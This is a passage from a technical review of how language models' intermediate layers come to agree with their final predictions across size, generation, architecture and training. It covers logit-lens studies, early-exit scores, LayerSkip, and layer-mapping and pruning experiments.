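The mean fraction of depth at which the models converge barely changes with size, but the spread widens a great deal. The 1.4B model converges earlier than the 70M model on common words (0.61 against 0.72) and later on rare words (0.90 against 0.79). For these two models on this task, the choice of words alone can therefore produce either trend.

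The delay grows from 0.4 layers in the 70M model to 7.0 in the 1.4B model, partly because the larger model has four times as many layers. As a share of depth, the delay still grows about fourfold. Measured in layers, it follows the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. The 1B model, with 16 layers, has a shorter delay than the 410M model, with 24. Depth doesn't explain all of the growth, though, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and the delay is roughly twice as long in the 1.4B model, which is wider.

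In that pair, the wider model converges earlier on average, by 0.07 of its depth or nearly two layers, whereas the wider of the two 28-layer Qwen2.5 models agreed later. The two studies differ in task and in how they define the point of agreement, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it is a good reason not to generalize from either pair about the effect of width.

The 70M model is hard to compare with the others because it gets only 30% to 67% of the copies right, depending on the band, while they get at least 92.9%. Its readouts therefore converge to a final prediction that is often wrong. Among the other models, the delay under the tuned lens still rises from 0.055 of total depth at 160M to 0.209 at 1.4B.

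A delay measured only with the logit lens could mean that the models keep rare words in an unfamiliar format for more layers, so Makou and colleagues also trained tuned lenses for all five models. Rare words still converged later in each model, with delays 0.73 to 1.25 times those under the logit lens. The delay shrank by about a quarter in the 1.4B model, so format may explain some of it there. They trained the tuned lenses on random token sequences, which would be a poor choice for ordinary prose but is less of a concern here because the prompts are also lists of random words.

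An experiment that doesn't use a lens also suggests that the answer appears only in late layers. Makou and colleagues copied the residual-stream vector at the last position from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. Copying at any of the first three layers never had this effect. In the four larger models, the success rate jumped from at most 6% to at least 73% within two to seven layers in the upper part of the network. Before that jump, the last position doesn't seem to hold the answer in any form that the model later uses.

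Why rare words take longer is still unclear. The length of a word's embedding vector didn't predict the delay, and the balance between attention and feedforward contributions hardly differed between bands. Late feedforward layers contribute slightly more to rare words, which may help explain the delay. It is also unclear whether the spread keeps widening at larger sizes, since the task is only copying and the largest of these models is smaller than the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the other study.

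### The last layers of deeper models

Older comparisons are consistent with this. Yom Din and colleagues' curves for four sizes of GPT-2 largely overlapped when plotted against relative depth. Belrose and colleagues' 2023 curves for Pythia measured perplexity rather than agreement, so they don't settle whether larger models reach agreement earlier. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tracked KL divergence under the logit lens in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. After about 90% of their layers, the models were still approaching their final distributions, some faster than before.

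Agreement may stay so late because of how the layers turn the residual stream vector. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle of each layer's turn in the Pythia models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. The first and last layers turn the vector by a large angle whatever the model's depth, close to 90 degrees in Pythia-410M. Each layer in between turns it less in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

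If the final prediction depends on the last layer's large turn, agreement can't be complete before that layer. One layer is a smaller fraction of a deeper model, so this would push agreement slightly later in relative depth as layers are added. The last phase that Lombardo and colleagues found would have the same effect, because it stays about the same length in deeper models. The large turn is only a partial explanation, because it need not change the prediction and can't account for differences between models with equal numbers of layers.

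The order of two models could also change at a higher threshold than the 0.3 that Hu and colleagues used, because accuracy rises more steeply across layers in some model sizes than in others. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measures this steepness by fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's accuracy by layer. In Pythia, steepness goes from 60.5 at 70M to 173.1 at 410M and 175.6 at 1.4B, then falls to 157.9 at 6.9B. In GPT-2, it also peaks at a middle size.

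*The Hard Decision Layer* reports a trend in the other direction. It locates the layer where a model's ranking of multiple-choice options changes most abruptly, and finds that this layer comes at an earlier fraction of depth in models with more parameters. It is layer 18 of 32 (0.56) in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 32 of 40 (0.80) in the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3. But the study covers only four models, each from a different family, so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences between them. The order also changes on the hardest of the four benchmarks, where the layer comes later in the Llama model (layer 23, or 0.72) than in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (0.69).

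Wei and colleagues find that within the Qwen3 and Llama families, larger models are in most cases better suited to early exit. However, their score relies mainly on the raw cosine similarity between logits, which a constant offset can inflate.

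## How much do model generation, architecture and training matter beside size?

Wei and colleagues found that larger models suit early exit better, but their main question was whether newer models still have redundant layers. They concluded that newer models have fewer. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Mamba families on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), giving every model the same 100 prompts from each benchmark. At each layer, they measured similarity to the final layer by the cosine of the hidden states, the cosine of the logits and top-10 overlap.

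### The early-exit adaptability score

To compare models with a single number, Wei and colleagues combined similarity with the computation an exit would save. Exiting at layer ℓ of L skips a share w(ℓ) of the layers. If S̃(ℓ) is the cosine at that layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

w(ℓ) = (L − ℓ) / L

A(ℓ) = S̃(ℓ)^α · w(ℓ)^(1−α)

early-exit adaptability score = average of A(ℓ) over layers 1 to L−1

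The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much similarity counts relative to savings.

Within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, this score usually rises with size, and Wei and colleagues single out models above 20 billion parameters as the most promising. They give no figures for the trend in the text, but they offer two explanations. Larger models have more layers and parameters, so more of them may be redundant. Developers also often distil a family's smaller models from its largest, training them to imitate it, which may pack more computation into each layer. If the second explanation is right, the trend partly reflects how developers train small models, and small models trained without distillation might not follow it.

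### What a score of 0.47 means

Wei and colleagues don't state the value of α, and they describe the rescaling only as linear. The natural choice is S̃ = (S + 1)/2. Suppose a model's intermediate logits are all at right angles to its final logits, so that every cosine is 0 and every S̃ is 0.5. Since w falls evenly from almost 1 to almost 0, the average of w^(1−α) is about 1/(2 − α), and

score ≈ 0.5^α / (2 − α)

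With equal weights (α = 0.5) this comes to 0.47, and it stays between 0.47 and 0.50 for every value of α. A model whose logits at every layer matched the final ones perfectly would score 1/(2 − α), or 0.67 with equal weights.

The published scores run from 0.35 to 0.59. If the rescaling is the natural one, a model whose intermediate logits were unrelated to its final ones would score 0.47, and 11 of the 19 models score lower than that. Such low scores are possible because cosines can be negative, and in Qwen2-7B (0.36) they were low or negative at most layers. But a constant offset in the logits can also make the cosine negative, so some of the differences between models may come from offsets. A different linear rescaling would change the 0.47 figure but would not remove the effect of offsets.

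The score also gives most of its weight to early layers, where an exit would save the most computation. With equal weights, the first half of the network accounts for 65% of the maximum score and the last quarter for 12.5%. But in most models, layers become similar enough to the final layer for a usable exit only in the last quarter.

In tests with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, exit rules based on hidden states or top-10 overlap kept accuracy at every threshold but skipped few layers. The rule based on logit cosine skipped many layers at low thresholds, and accuracy collapsed. Wei and colleagues, who tested all three, saw this sensitivity to the threshold as a reason to base their score on the logit cosine. The sensitivity helps in adjusting how many layers to skip, but it also shows that the logit cosine can be fairly high at layers where exiting leads to wrong answers, which is a weakness in a measure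 of agreement.

### Llama got worse and Qwen got better

This score drops after Llama 2 but shows no general decline since. Among the 7-to-8-billion-parameter Llama models, it falls from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.46 for Llama 3 and 0.44 for Llama 3.3. Among the Qwen models, it rises from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, has the highest score, 0.59. Excluding models adapted for early exit, the seven models from 2024 average 0.44 and the seven from 2025 average 0.47.

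A second experiment by Wei and colleagues provides better evidence, because it measured how many layers each model could skip. They used an "oracle", an exit rule that uses the model's final logits, which a working system wouldn't have yet. The model exits at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final ones. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than five percentage points.

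| Model | Adaptability score | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip an average of about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token, compared with about 0.06 for Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. Four of the six models could skip less than 1% of their layers on either test.

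The score ranks the six models in the same order as the GSM8K results, which Wei and colleagues take as support for it. However, the oracle's exit rule uses the same logit cosine as the score, so this isn't an independent check. The score is also a poor guide to how many layers a model can skip. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama 2 7B but could skip only a small fraction as many layers. Each test has 100 prompts, so five percentage points is five answers and the thresholds are noisy. Qwen2-7B got 24% on MMLU with all its layers, which is no better than guessing among four options.

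Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but the bound applies only to this particular rule. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) decoded every layer of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama while it wrote a short Python function. The token it eventually chose first appeared after 23.45 of 32 layers on average, so a perfect predictor could have saved about a quarter of the computation. This was a single prompt, and some early matches were unstable. For one token, the model predicted "range" at layer 7, dropped it between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to it.

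### Half-way through Llama 2 and Llama 3

Elhoushi and colleagues also measured how well the middle layer of several Llama models predicts text through the model's own unembedding. We can use their figures to compare the effects of size and generation on a measure that offsets can't affect. The gap in the table is the difference in log perplexity between the middle and final layers, which approximates the average KL divergence between their predictions if the final layer is well calibrated.

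| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia, last layer | Middle layer | Gap (nats) | MMLU, last layer | MMLU, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.32 | 1,900 | 6.1 | 46.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.97 | 507 | 4.8 | 55.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 | 110,000 | 9.9 | 66.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.52 | 218,000 | 10.1 | 31.2% | 25.8% |

The gap narrows by 1.3 nats from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, but widens by 3.8 nats from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, about four times that of Llama 2. If the larger vocabulary only raised the loss of an uninformed guess, it could account for at most about 1.4 nats of the increase. The middle layer of Llama 3 8B barely improves on a model that gives every token the same probability, which would have a perplexity of 128,256.

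The change is easier to see on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. The middle layer of Llama 2 7B has about two thirds of the final layer's advantage over guessing, and the middle layer of Llama 2 13B has four fifths, but in Llama 3 8B the share is only 6%. The middle layers of Llama 2 could rank the letters A to D fairly well, even though their predictions over the whole vocabulary were poor. The middle layer of Llama 3 has almost none of this ability, although its final layer performs much better than Llama 2's.

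The size effect is less consistent in Llama 3. The 8B model's middle layer has lower perplexity than the 1B model's on Wikipedia but higher perplexity on books and code.

### More training, with the size held constant

Elhoushi and colleagues suspected that the difference between the generations comes from the amount of training. According to Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. To test this, Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters three times, on roughly 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. More tokens improved the last layer but drastically raised the middle layer's perplexity on code. All three runs had the same number of steps, so those with more tokens used larger batches, which may also have contributed.

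Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Early in training, similarity to the final layer rises roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. By the final checkpoint, it stays low through the middle layers and rises only near the last layer. They interpret this as specialization, with the middle layers performing more distinct computations that resemble the output less.

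These experiments vary training without varying size, which comparisons between released models can't do. They also suggest another explanation for the scale result. Developers often train every size in a family on about the same number of tokens, so the smaller models get more training per parameter. If more training per parameter makes agreement occur later in the network, the larger models would agree earlier just because they got less of it. This is a guess, and testing it would require models of several sizes trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

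### Mixtures of experts, state-space models and normalization

Wei and colleagues compared models with three different architectures. In Qwen3-8B, a dense transformer, every token goes through the same feedforward network at each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many smaller feedforward networks per layer and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so it uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Mamba-Codestral-7B is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a fixed-size running summary that it updates at each token. Logit similarity rose gradually in the dense model. Wei and colleagues judged the mixture-of-experts model less suitable for early exit and the state-space model least suitable.

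Their own scores include several counterexamples. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, has the highest score. Llama 4 Scout, also a mixture-of-experts model, scores 0.47, above every Llama 3 model in the list that had no special training for early exit. Mamba2-7B scores 0.48, also above Llama 3 8B. The two Qwen3 models are the fairest comparison because they share a developer and a generation, but they differ in total size. One model per architecture isn't enough to rank architectures.

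The position of the normalization has a more predictable effect, because it changes what the logit lens computes. Most current language models normalize a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feedforward step, and add the result to the stream itself:

h(next) = h + F(Norm(h))

Some models add first and then normalize the sum:

h(next) = Norm(h + F(h))

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela, explains why the placement of normalization matters. In a model that normalizes before each step, no normalization acts directly on the residual stream, so an intermediate vector can go straight to the final normalization and the unembedding. In a model that normalizes after each step, the vector would still have to pass through every remaining normalization to reach the form used to compute the output. Leela normalizes after each step, so its early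 layers can look further from the output than they would in the other design. This difference affects comparisons with older models such as BERT, but it can't explain the differences between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both normalize before each step.

### Instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues found that the intermediate logits of Qwen3-4B became similar to the final logits at later layers in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) tested the same idea without relying on the logit cosine, using six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It uses KL divergence with the intermediate distribution first, so its values aren't comparable with those from the reverse order.

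In all six pairs, the tuned model stayed further from its own final prediction in the late layers. Tuning can make final predictions more confident, which could raise the divergence by itself, so Zhou matched tokens from the two models by the confidence, entropy and top-two margin of their final predictions. The tuned models were still further away, by 0.425 nats under the logit lens and 0.762 under the tuned lens. If the gap came only from a difference in format, the tuned lens should have shrunk it. Zhou also found that the top prediction changed more often in the remaining layers of the tuned models, by 0.203 changes per token.

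Part of the effect depends on the prompt format. Unlike base models, tuned models normally take prompts with special markers around each turn of a conversation. When Zhou gave both versions the same continuation, the tuned models were further from their final predictions than the base models were, by 1.181 nats with the markers and 0.549 nats without them.

To find where the delay arises, Zhou exchanged feedforward networks between the base and tuned versions of each model, one block of about 40% of the layers at a time. The averages reported here exclude DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Putting the tuned model's late block into the base model raised the divergence over the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats, while the early and middle blocks lowered it slightly. Putting the base model's late block into the tuned model reduced the divergence by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10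 for the early block and 0.23 for the middle one. A random disturbance of matched size had almost no effect. In a follow-up check, however, the 0.34-nat increase shrank to 0.07 nats and could have been zero, so the location is less certain.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the saturation layer, which they call commitment depth. They asked models factual questions, kept the answers the model gave a probability of at least 95%, and applied the logit lens to the first token of each answer.

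| Average commitment depth (share of layers) | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.852 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.878 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.982 | 0.982 |

The averages for both base and tuned models are all at or above 0.85. This may seem late, since the model ended up nearly certain of these answers. Tuning moved Qwen3-8B's commitment on correct answers nearly four of its 36 layers later, but moved Mistral 7B's by less than half a layer. The Qwen3-8B shift, about a tenth of the model's depth, is similar to the difference Hu and colleagues found between the instruction-tuned 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, measured by top-5 overlap.

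Mistral 7B is also one of Zhou's six pairs. The two results are compatible, because the top token can settle at the same layer in both versions while the rest of the tuned model's distribution is still further from its final state. Hu and colleagues found almost no effect in the two larger Qwen2.5 sizes, where the base and tuned versions crossed both logit-lens thresholds within a layer of each other. Their KL threshold is half of each model's maximum, so if tuning raised the divergence by the same factor at every layer, the crossing point wouldn't move. Instruction tuning therefore seems to delay full agreement in many models but to change the layer where the top token settles in only some.

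### Training the middle layers to predict

Ordinary training rewards only the last layer's prediction, so the middle layers have no particular reason to suit the unembedding. LayerSkip, the method of Elhoushi and colleagues, gives them one. During training, it skips layers at random, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum of 10% or 20% at the last. It also adds a prediction loss at the intermediate layers:

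loss = sum over layers of (weight of the layer) × (loss when the unembedding reads that layer)

LayerSkip trains the model so that the same unembedding works at every layer, and its loss gives later layers larger weights. A tuned lens instead leaves the model fixed and adapts the readout.

The effect of this training is far larger than any difference between sizes or generations in the earlier table. After continued training on 52 billion tokens, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B's middle layer on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.12, which narrowed the gap to its last layer from 6.1 nats to 0.6. For Llama 3 8B, training on 419 billion tokens narrowed the gap from 9.9 nats to 0.8, but the last layer's MMLU accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.5%. In Llama 2 13B, last-layer accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

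After retraining, the middle layer of Llama 2 7B produced fluent text instead of nonsense, but most of the model's correct answers still depended on later layers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with open answers, the middle layer got 4.1% right and the last layer got 23.2%.

This also provides a check on the adaptability score, because we know the change in agreement is large here. Wei and colleagues give the LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B a score of 0.54, against 0.46 for the original. The score rose by 0.08 when the middle layer's perplexity fell by a factor of about 9,000, and it remained below that of GPT-OSS-20B, which isn't among the models trained for early exit.

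Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *EE-LLM*, instead trained models with early exits from scratch. They put exits at a quarter and half of the depth of models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added each exit's loss, with a smaller weight, to the final layer's loss. The final layer's loss was close to that of an ordinary model, or slightly lower. Generating tokens from an early exit when its prediction was confident often doubled the speed of text generation, with comparable scores on question answering and summarization. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) sets target exit rates from the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final layer's, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to match them, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward earlier exits.

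Chen, Pan and colleagues conjecture that larger models will gain more, because their early exits are more capable. A result from Elhoushi and colleagues fits this. They used an early layer to draft several tokens and the full model to check them, so the share of drafted tokens accepted approximates top-1 agreement. Two models trained from scratch with LayerSkip both drafted from layer 8. The full model accepted 77.4% of drafted tokens in the 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 77.8% in the 32-layer model with 7 billion. The larger model reached about the same agreement at a quarter of its depth instead of a third, though at the same layer number. This comparison covers only two models, on one summarization task and after little training, but it suggests that late agreement in large models can be avoided.

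### Why the two scale results can both hold

Wei and colleagues find that larger Qwen3 and Llama models have better adaptability scores, while Hu and colleagues find that larger Qwen2.5 models reach agreement at the same or a later relative depth. Besides covering different families, the studies use different measures. The adaptability score averages a logit cosine over nearly all layers, giving more weight to the early ones, while Hu and colleagues look for the layer where KL or top-5 overlap crosses a threshold.

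An example shows how far apart these can be. Model A has a cosine of 0 with its final logits until 86% of its depth, then matches them completely. Model B has a cosine of 0.1 until 96%, then matches completely. With equal weights and the natural rescaling, the scores are

A: 0.48

B: 0.50

B matches its final layer at a later depth but still scores higher. Delaying the match by a tenth of the depth lowers B's score by less than 0.01, because an exit so near the end saves little computation. The extra 0.1 of cosine in all the earlier layers raises the score by more than 0.02. An offset in the logits could produce that 0.1 by itself. If the logits are otherwise unrelated, a shared average one third as large as their standard deviation is enough.

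Some of the trend in Wei and colleagues' results may still be real. By a measure that offsets don't affect, the middle layer is closer to the last layer in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. A larger model can be closer to its final prediction halfway through and still need its last few layers to pass a given threshold. In Qwen3, only the smaller models tie the embedding to the unembedding, which could lower their scores for a reason unrelated to size.

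The threshold results are more direct evidence of when the layers come to agree, though they are unstable. Recomputing the Qwen3 and Llama comparisons with KL divergence, or with the mean subtracted from the logits, would show how much of the size trend remains.

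## What do the additional layers of larger models do?

If a 28-layer model and a 64-layer model reach agreement with their final layers at about the same relative depth, the larger one takes more than twice as many layers to do so. The extra layers could do work that the smaller model has too few layers to do, or they could divide the same work into smaller steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for evidence of both in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families and concluded that larger models do the same work in smaller steps. They took most of their measurements on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems.

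### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

One way to measure a layer's contribution is to divide the length of the vector it adds by the length of the residual stream it adds to. In the Llama models, this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Some of the drop may occur simply because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. A contribution of length 5 is half the length of a stream of length 10 but a twentieth the length of a stream of length 100. A low ratio also doesn't show that a layer is unimportant, because even a short contribution can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model predicts.

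The direction of the contributions changes at about the same place. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each contribution and the stream it joins, because the stream points in almost the same direction from one layer to the next. Layers in the first half tend to cancel part of what the stream contains, while those in the second half tend to reinforce it. Hu and colleagues later applied the same measure to Qwen2.5.

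To find out which layers the others depend on, they skipped one layer at a time and ran the rest of the model. If Δh(ℓ) is what layer ℓ normally adds and Δh′(ℓ) is what it adds when layer s is missing, then

effect of s on ℓ = ‖Δh(ℓ) − Δh′(ℓ)‖ / ‖Δh(ℓ)‖

An effect of 0 means that layer ℓ's contribution does not change, and an effect of 1 means that it changes by as much as its usual size. They also recorded how much the output probabilities changed.

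They ran this test in two ways. In the first, they skipped the layer at every position and measured the effect everywhere, including on the token the model was about to predict. In the second, they skipped it only up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect on later positions, which the change could reach only through attention.

| Effect of skipping one layer (Llama 3.1 70B) | Layer in the first half | Layer in the second half |
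|---|---|---|
| On what later layers add | strong | weak |
| On predictions at later positions | strong | weak |
| On predictions at all positions, including the current one | strong | strong |

Late layers in this model therefore mainly affect the current prediction and compute little that later tokens use. According to the paper's abstract, late layers have a much smaller effect on "output predictions", but that applies only to future tokens.

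The logit lens also shows a change near the middle. In the first half of the network, the readout has little in common with the output. Around mid-network, its KL divergence from the final distribution begins to fall and its top-5 overlap begins to rise. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the logit lens misses information that is not in the final layer's format, but the skipping test uses no lens and also shows a change near the middle. The very late thresholds that Hu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 are consistent with this, since agreement can begin to rise at the middle and still be low at nine tenths of the depth.

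The split is less clear in Qwen 3. The 8B and 14B models show a milder form of it, but the 64-layer 32B model uses all its layers, and its late layers matter more than its early ones. Its early layers seem to collect information without building on one another's results from earlier positions. Layers start building on those results at around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of the information between positions. The 405-billion-parameter Llama divides in the same way as the 70B, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model has an active first half and a less active second half.

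### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

For a direct test of whether deeper models do new work, Csordás and colleagues took Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

error = ‖h(large) − map(h(small))‖ / ‖h(large)‖

This took over 1,300 maps and 80 days of GPU time. The two models must share a tokenizer, and neither should be distilled from the other, because distillation alone could produce the match.

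The best matches between the two models' layers lay at equal relative depth, along a clear diagonal. This is the pattern expected if the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers: layer 24 of its 48 would best match layer 14 of the smaller model's 28, because both are halfway through. If the larger model instead repeated the smaller model's computation and then went further, its first 28 layers would match the smaller model's layers one for one, and the smaller model would predict its last 20 poorly.

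The test covers only one pair of models, as the paper acknowledges. A diagonal shows which layers match best, but not how well they match. The error is measured over the whole vector, so a few outlier dimensions could dominate the error, and the part of the vector that determines the next token may be small.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found a similar diagonal without fitting any maps. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and listed, for each text at each layer, its ten nearest neighbours, meaning the other texts with the most similar vectors. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. Two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbours on average.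 Every pair of models showed a statistically significant diagonal.

The correspondence isn't strictly proportional, though. Layer 10 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.31, while layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is at 0.48. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture, so some stages can take up more of one model than another. In a controlled experiment, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of different depths on the same artificial data. These models also spread the same computation over however many layers they had, as long as they had enough to perform it.

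### What stretching predicts for agreement

If a deeper model were an exactly stretched copy of a shallower one, the two models would show the same agreement with their final layers at any given relative depth. The layer number at which a model reached agreement and the number of layers remaining would both grow in proportion to its depth.

Measurements on the two Qwen2.5 sizes from the mapping test don't fit this. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model crosses Hu and colleagues' top-5 overlap threshold at 0.86 of its depth. If the 48-layer 14B model were a stretched copy, it would cross the threshold at around layer 41, but it crosses at layer 46.

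The mapping test allows for differences in format, which delay agreement under the logit lens. The last phase that Lombardo and colleagues found also barely stretches in deeper models. But after a linear correction, Yom Din and colleagues' curves for four sizes of GPT-2 largely overlapped when plotted against relative depth, as expected from stretching.

Stretching also predicts that models won't make special use of late layers for hard problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computations or predictions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of steps in questions that chain several facts together. Curth and colleagues found a partial exception in their family stories. They copied hidden states between stories that differed in one relationship,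 to see at which layers information about that relationship moved to the final position. In pretrained models, this movement was generally spread over more layers when the chain of relationships was longer.

Training may partly explain the fixed use of depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was larger when training didn't also require them to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same problems made only a marginal difference.

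### Are the late layers idle?

Pruning experiments suggest that many late layers contribute little. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), earlier work found that models keep more than 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20% to 25% of their layers.

The skipping test on Llama 3.1 70B is evidence against this reading, because removing a late layer changes the current prediction about as much as removing an early one. The test measures the largest change in probability, so a few sensitive tokens could produce this result. Belrose and colleagues measured average effects in Pythia-6.9B and found that deleting any single layer after the first barely changed the predictions. Both findings can be true if each late layer matters a lot for some tokens and very little for most.

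Classification tests also miss much of what late layers do, since a model's probabilities can shift considerably without changing which of four options ranks first. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, argue that claims that layers are redundant usually rest on such narrow tests. When pruned models must write out a solution, as on GSM8K, they often fail. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers could stop models from benefiting from longer reasoning, while their performance on knowledge questions stayed stable. The pruned models fell into loops, and a small amount of fine-tuning recovered little of the lost performance.

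*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), the work most often cited for the view that late layers are dispensable, found that small errors did not accumulate when pruned models gave long answers to knowledge questions. This suggests that accumulated errors are not the explanation, and the paper takes it as initial evidence that deeper layers help with reasoning in particular.

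Late layers may also adjust the model's confidence. In Curth and colleagues' family stories, the distribution became more concentrated once the family words were readable, then spread out again in the final layers. They suggest this may improve calibration. Such a change would affect KL divergence but might not affect top-1 agreement.

Deeper models do perform better overall. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found depth to be a highly significant predictor of scores after accounting for width. (Deeper models may also have had more or better training data, so the regression doesn't prove that depth is the cause.)

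### Why loss might fall in inverse proportion to depth

Liu and colleagues, who measured how far each layer turns the residual stream, also estimated how much additional layers improve prediction. They took 203 training runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, leaving out the 40 with the highest losses, and fitted

loss = a / width^α + b / depth^β + c / data^γ + constant

The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value of 1 for inverse proportion, where doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depth can reduce. Excluding the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula also predicted held-out runs to within about 0.4%.

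The exponent is less certain than the good fit suggests. Depth in the Chinchilla models grew roughly as width to the power 0.67, so a term in 1/width behaves much like a term in 1/depth^1.5, which is hard to separate from 1/depth^1.2 in the fit. Refitting on resampled data gave an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the original error of 0.3. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that losses in the Pythia models are also consistent with inverse scaling in depth.

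Their explanation is averaging. Suppose each of L layers makes a rough estimate of the whole change needed to get from input to prediction, and contributes 1/L of it. If the layers' errors are independent, they partly cancel:

total error ≈ √L × (1/L) = 1/√L

Close to its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/L.

Liu and colleagues found little evidence for two other ways a model could use its layers. If layers built successively higher levels of abstraction, simple inputs should stop changing early, but only 0.4% of tokens in Pythia-410M did so, mostly the first tokens of documents. The layers could instead be steps along a smooth path, which a model with more layers would follow more closely. Successive updates would then point in similar directions, but they were only weakly correlated in the models studied.

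To compare averaging with a smooth path, the researchers trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the larger network's layers had unrelated weights, loss fell in inverse proportion to depth (an exponent of 1). When its layers all had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent was also near 1 early in training but approached 3 after enough training. An exponent near 1 could therefore also come from a smooth path and incomplete training, so the weak correlation between successive updates is better evidence for averaging.

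Averaging alone would make deeper models agree with their final layers slightly earlier. Suppose every layer adds an equal share of the same vector plus an independent error, and ignore the embedding. After a fraction x of the layers, the cosine with the final vector is roughly

√( x(1 + q) / (x + q) )

where q is the squared length of the final error divided by that of the shared part. Doubling the depth halves q. With q = 1, the cosine halfway through is 0.82, and with q = 0.5 it is 0.87. Comparisons within model families show no reliable shift towards earlier agreement, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

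Liu and colleagues allow for a more structured version, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. In Pythia-12B, for example, one group seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group seems to extract "Seattle". If every group grows in proportion as models get deeper, the boundaries between groups stay at the same relative depth, as in the mapping test.

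### Other explanations

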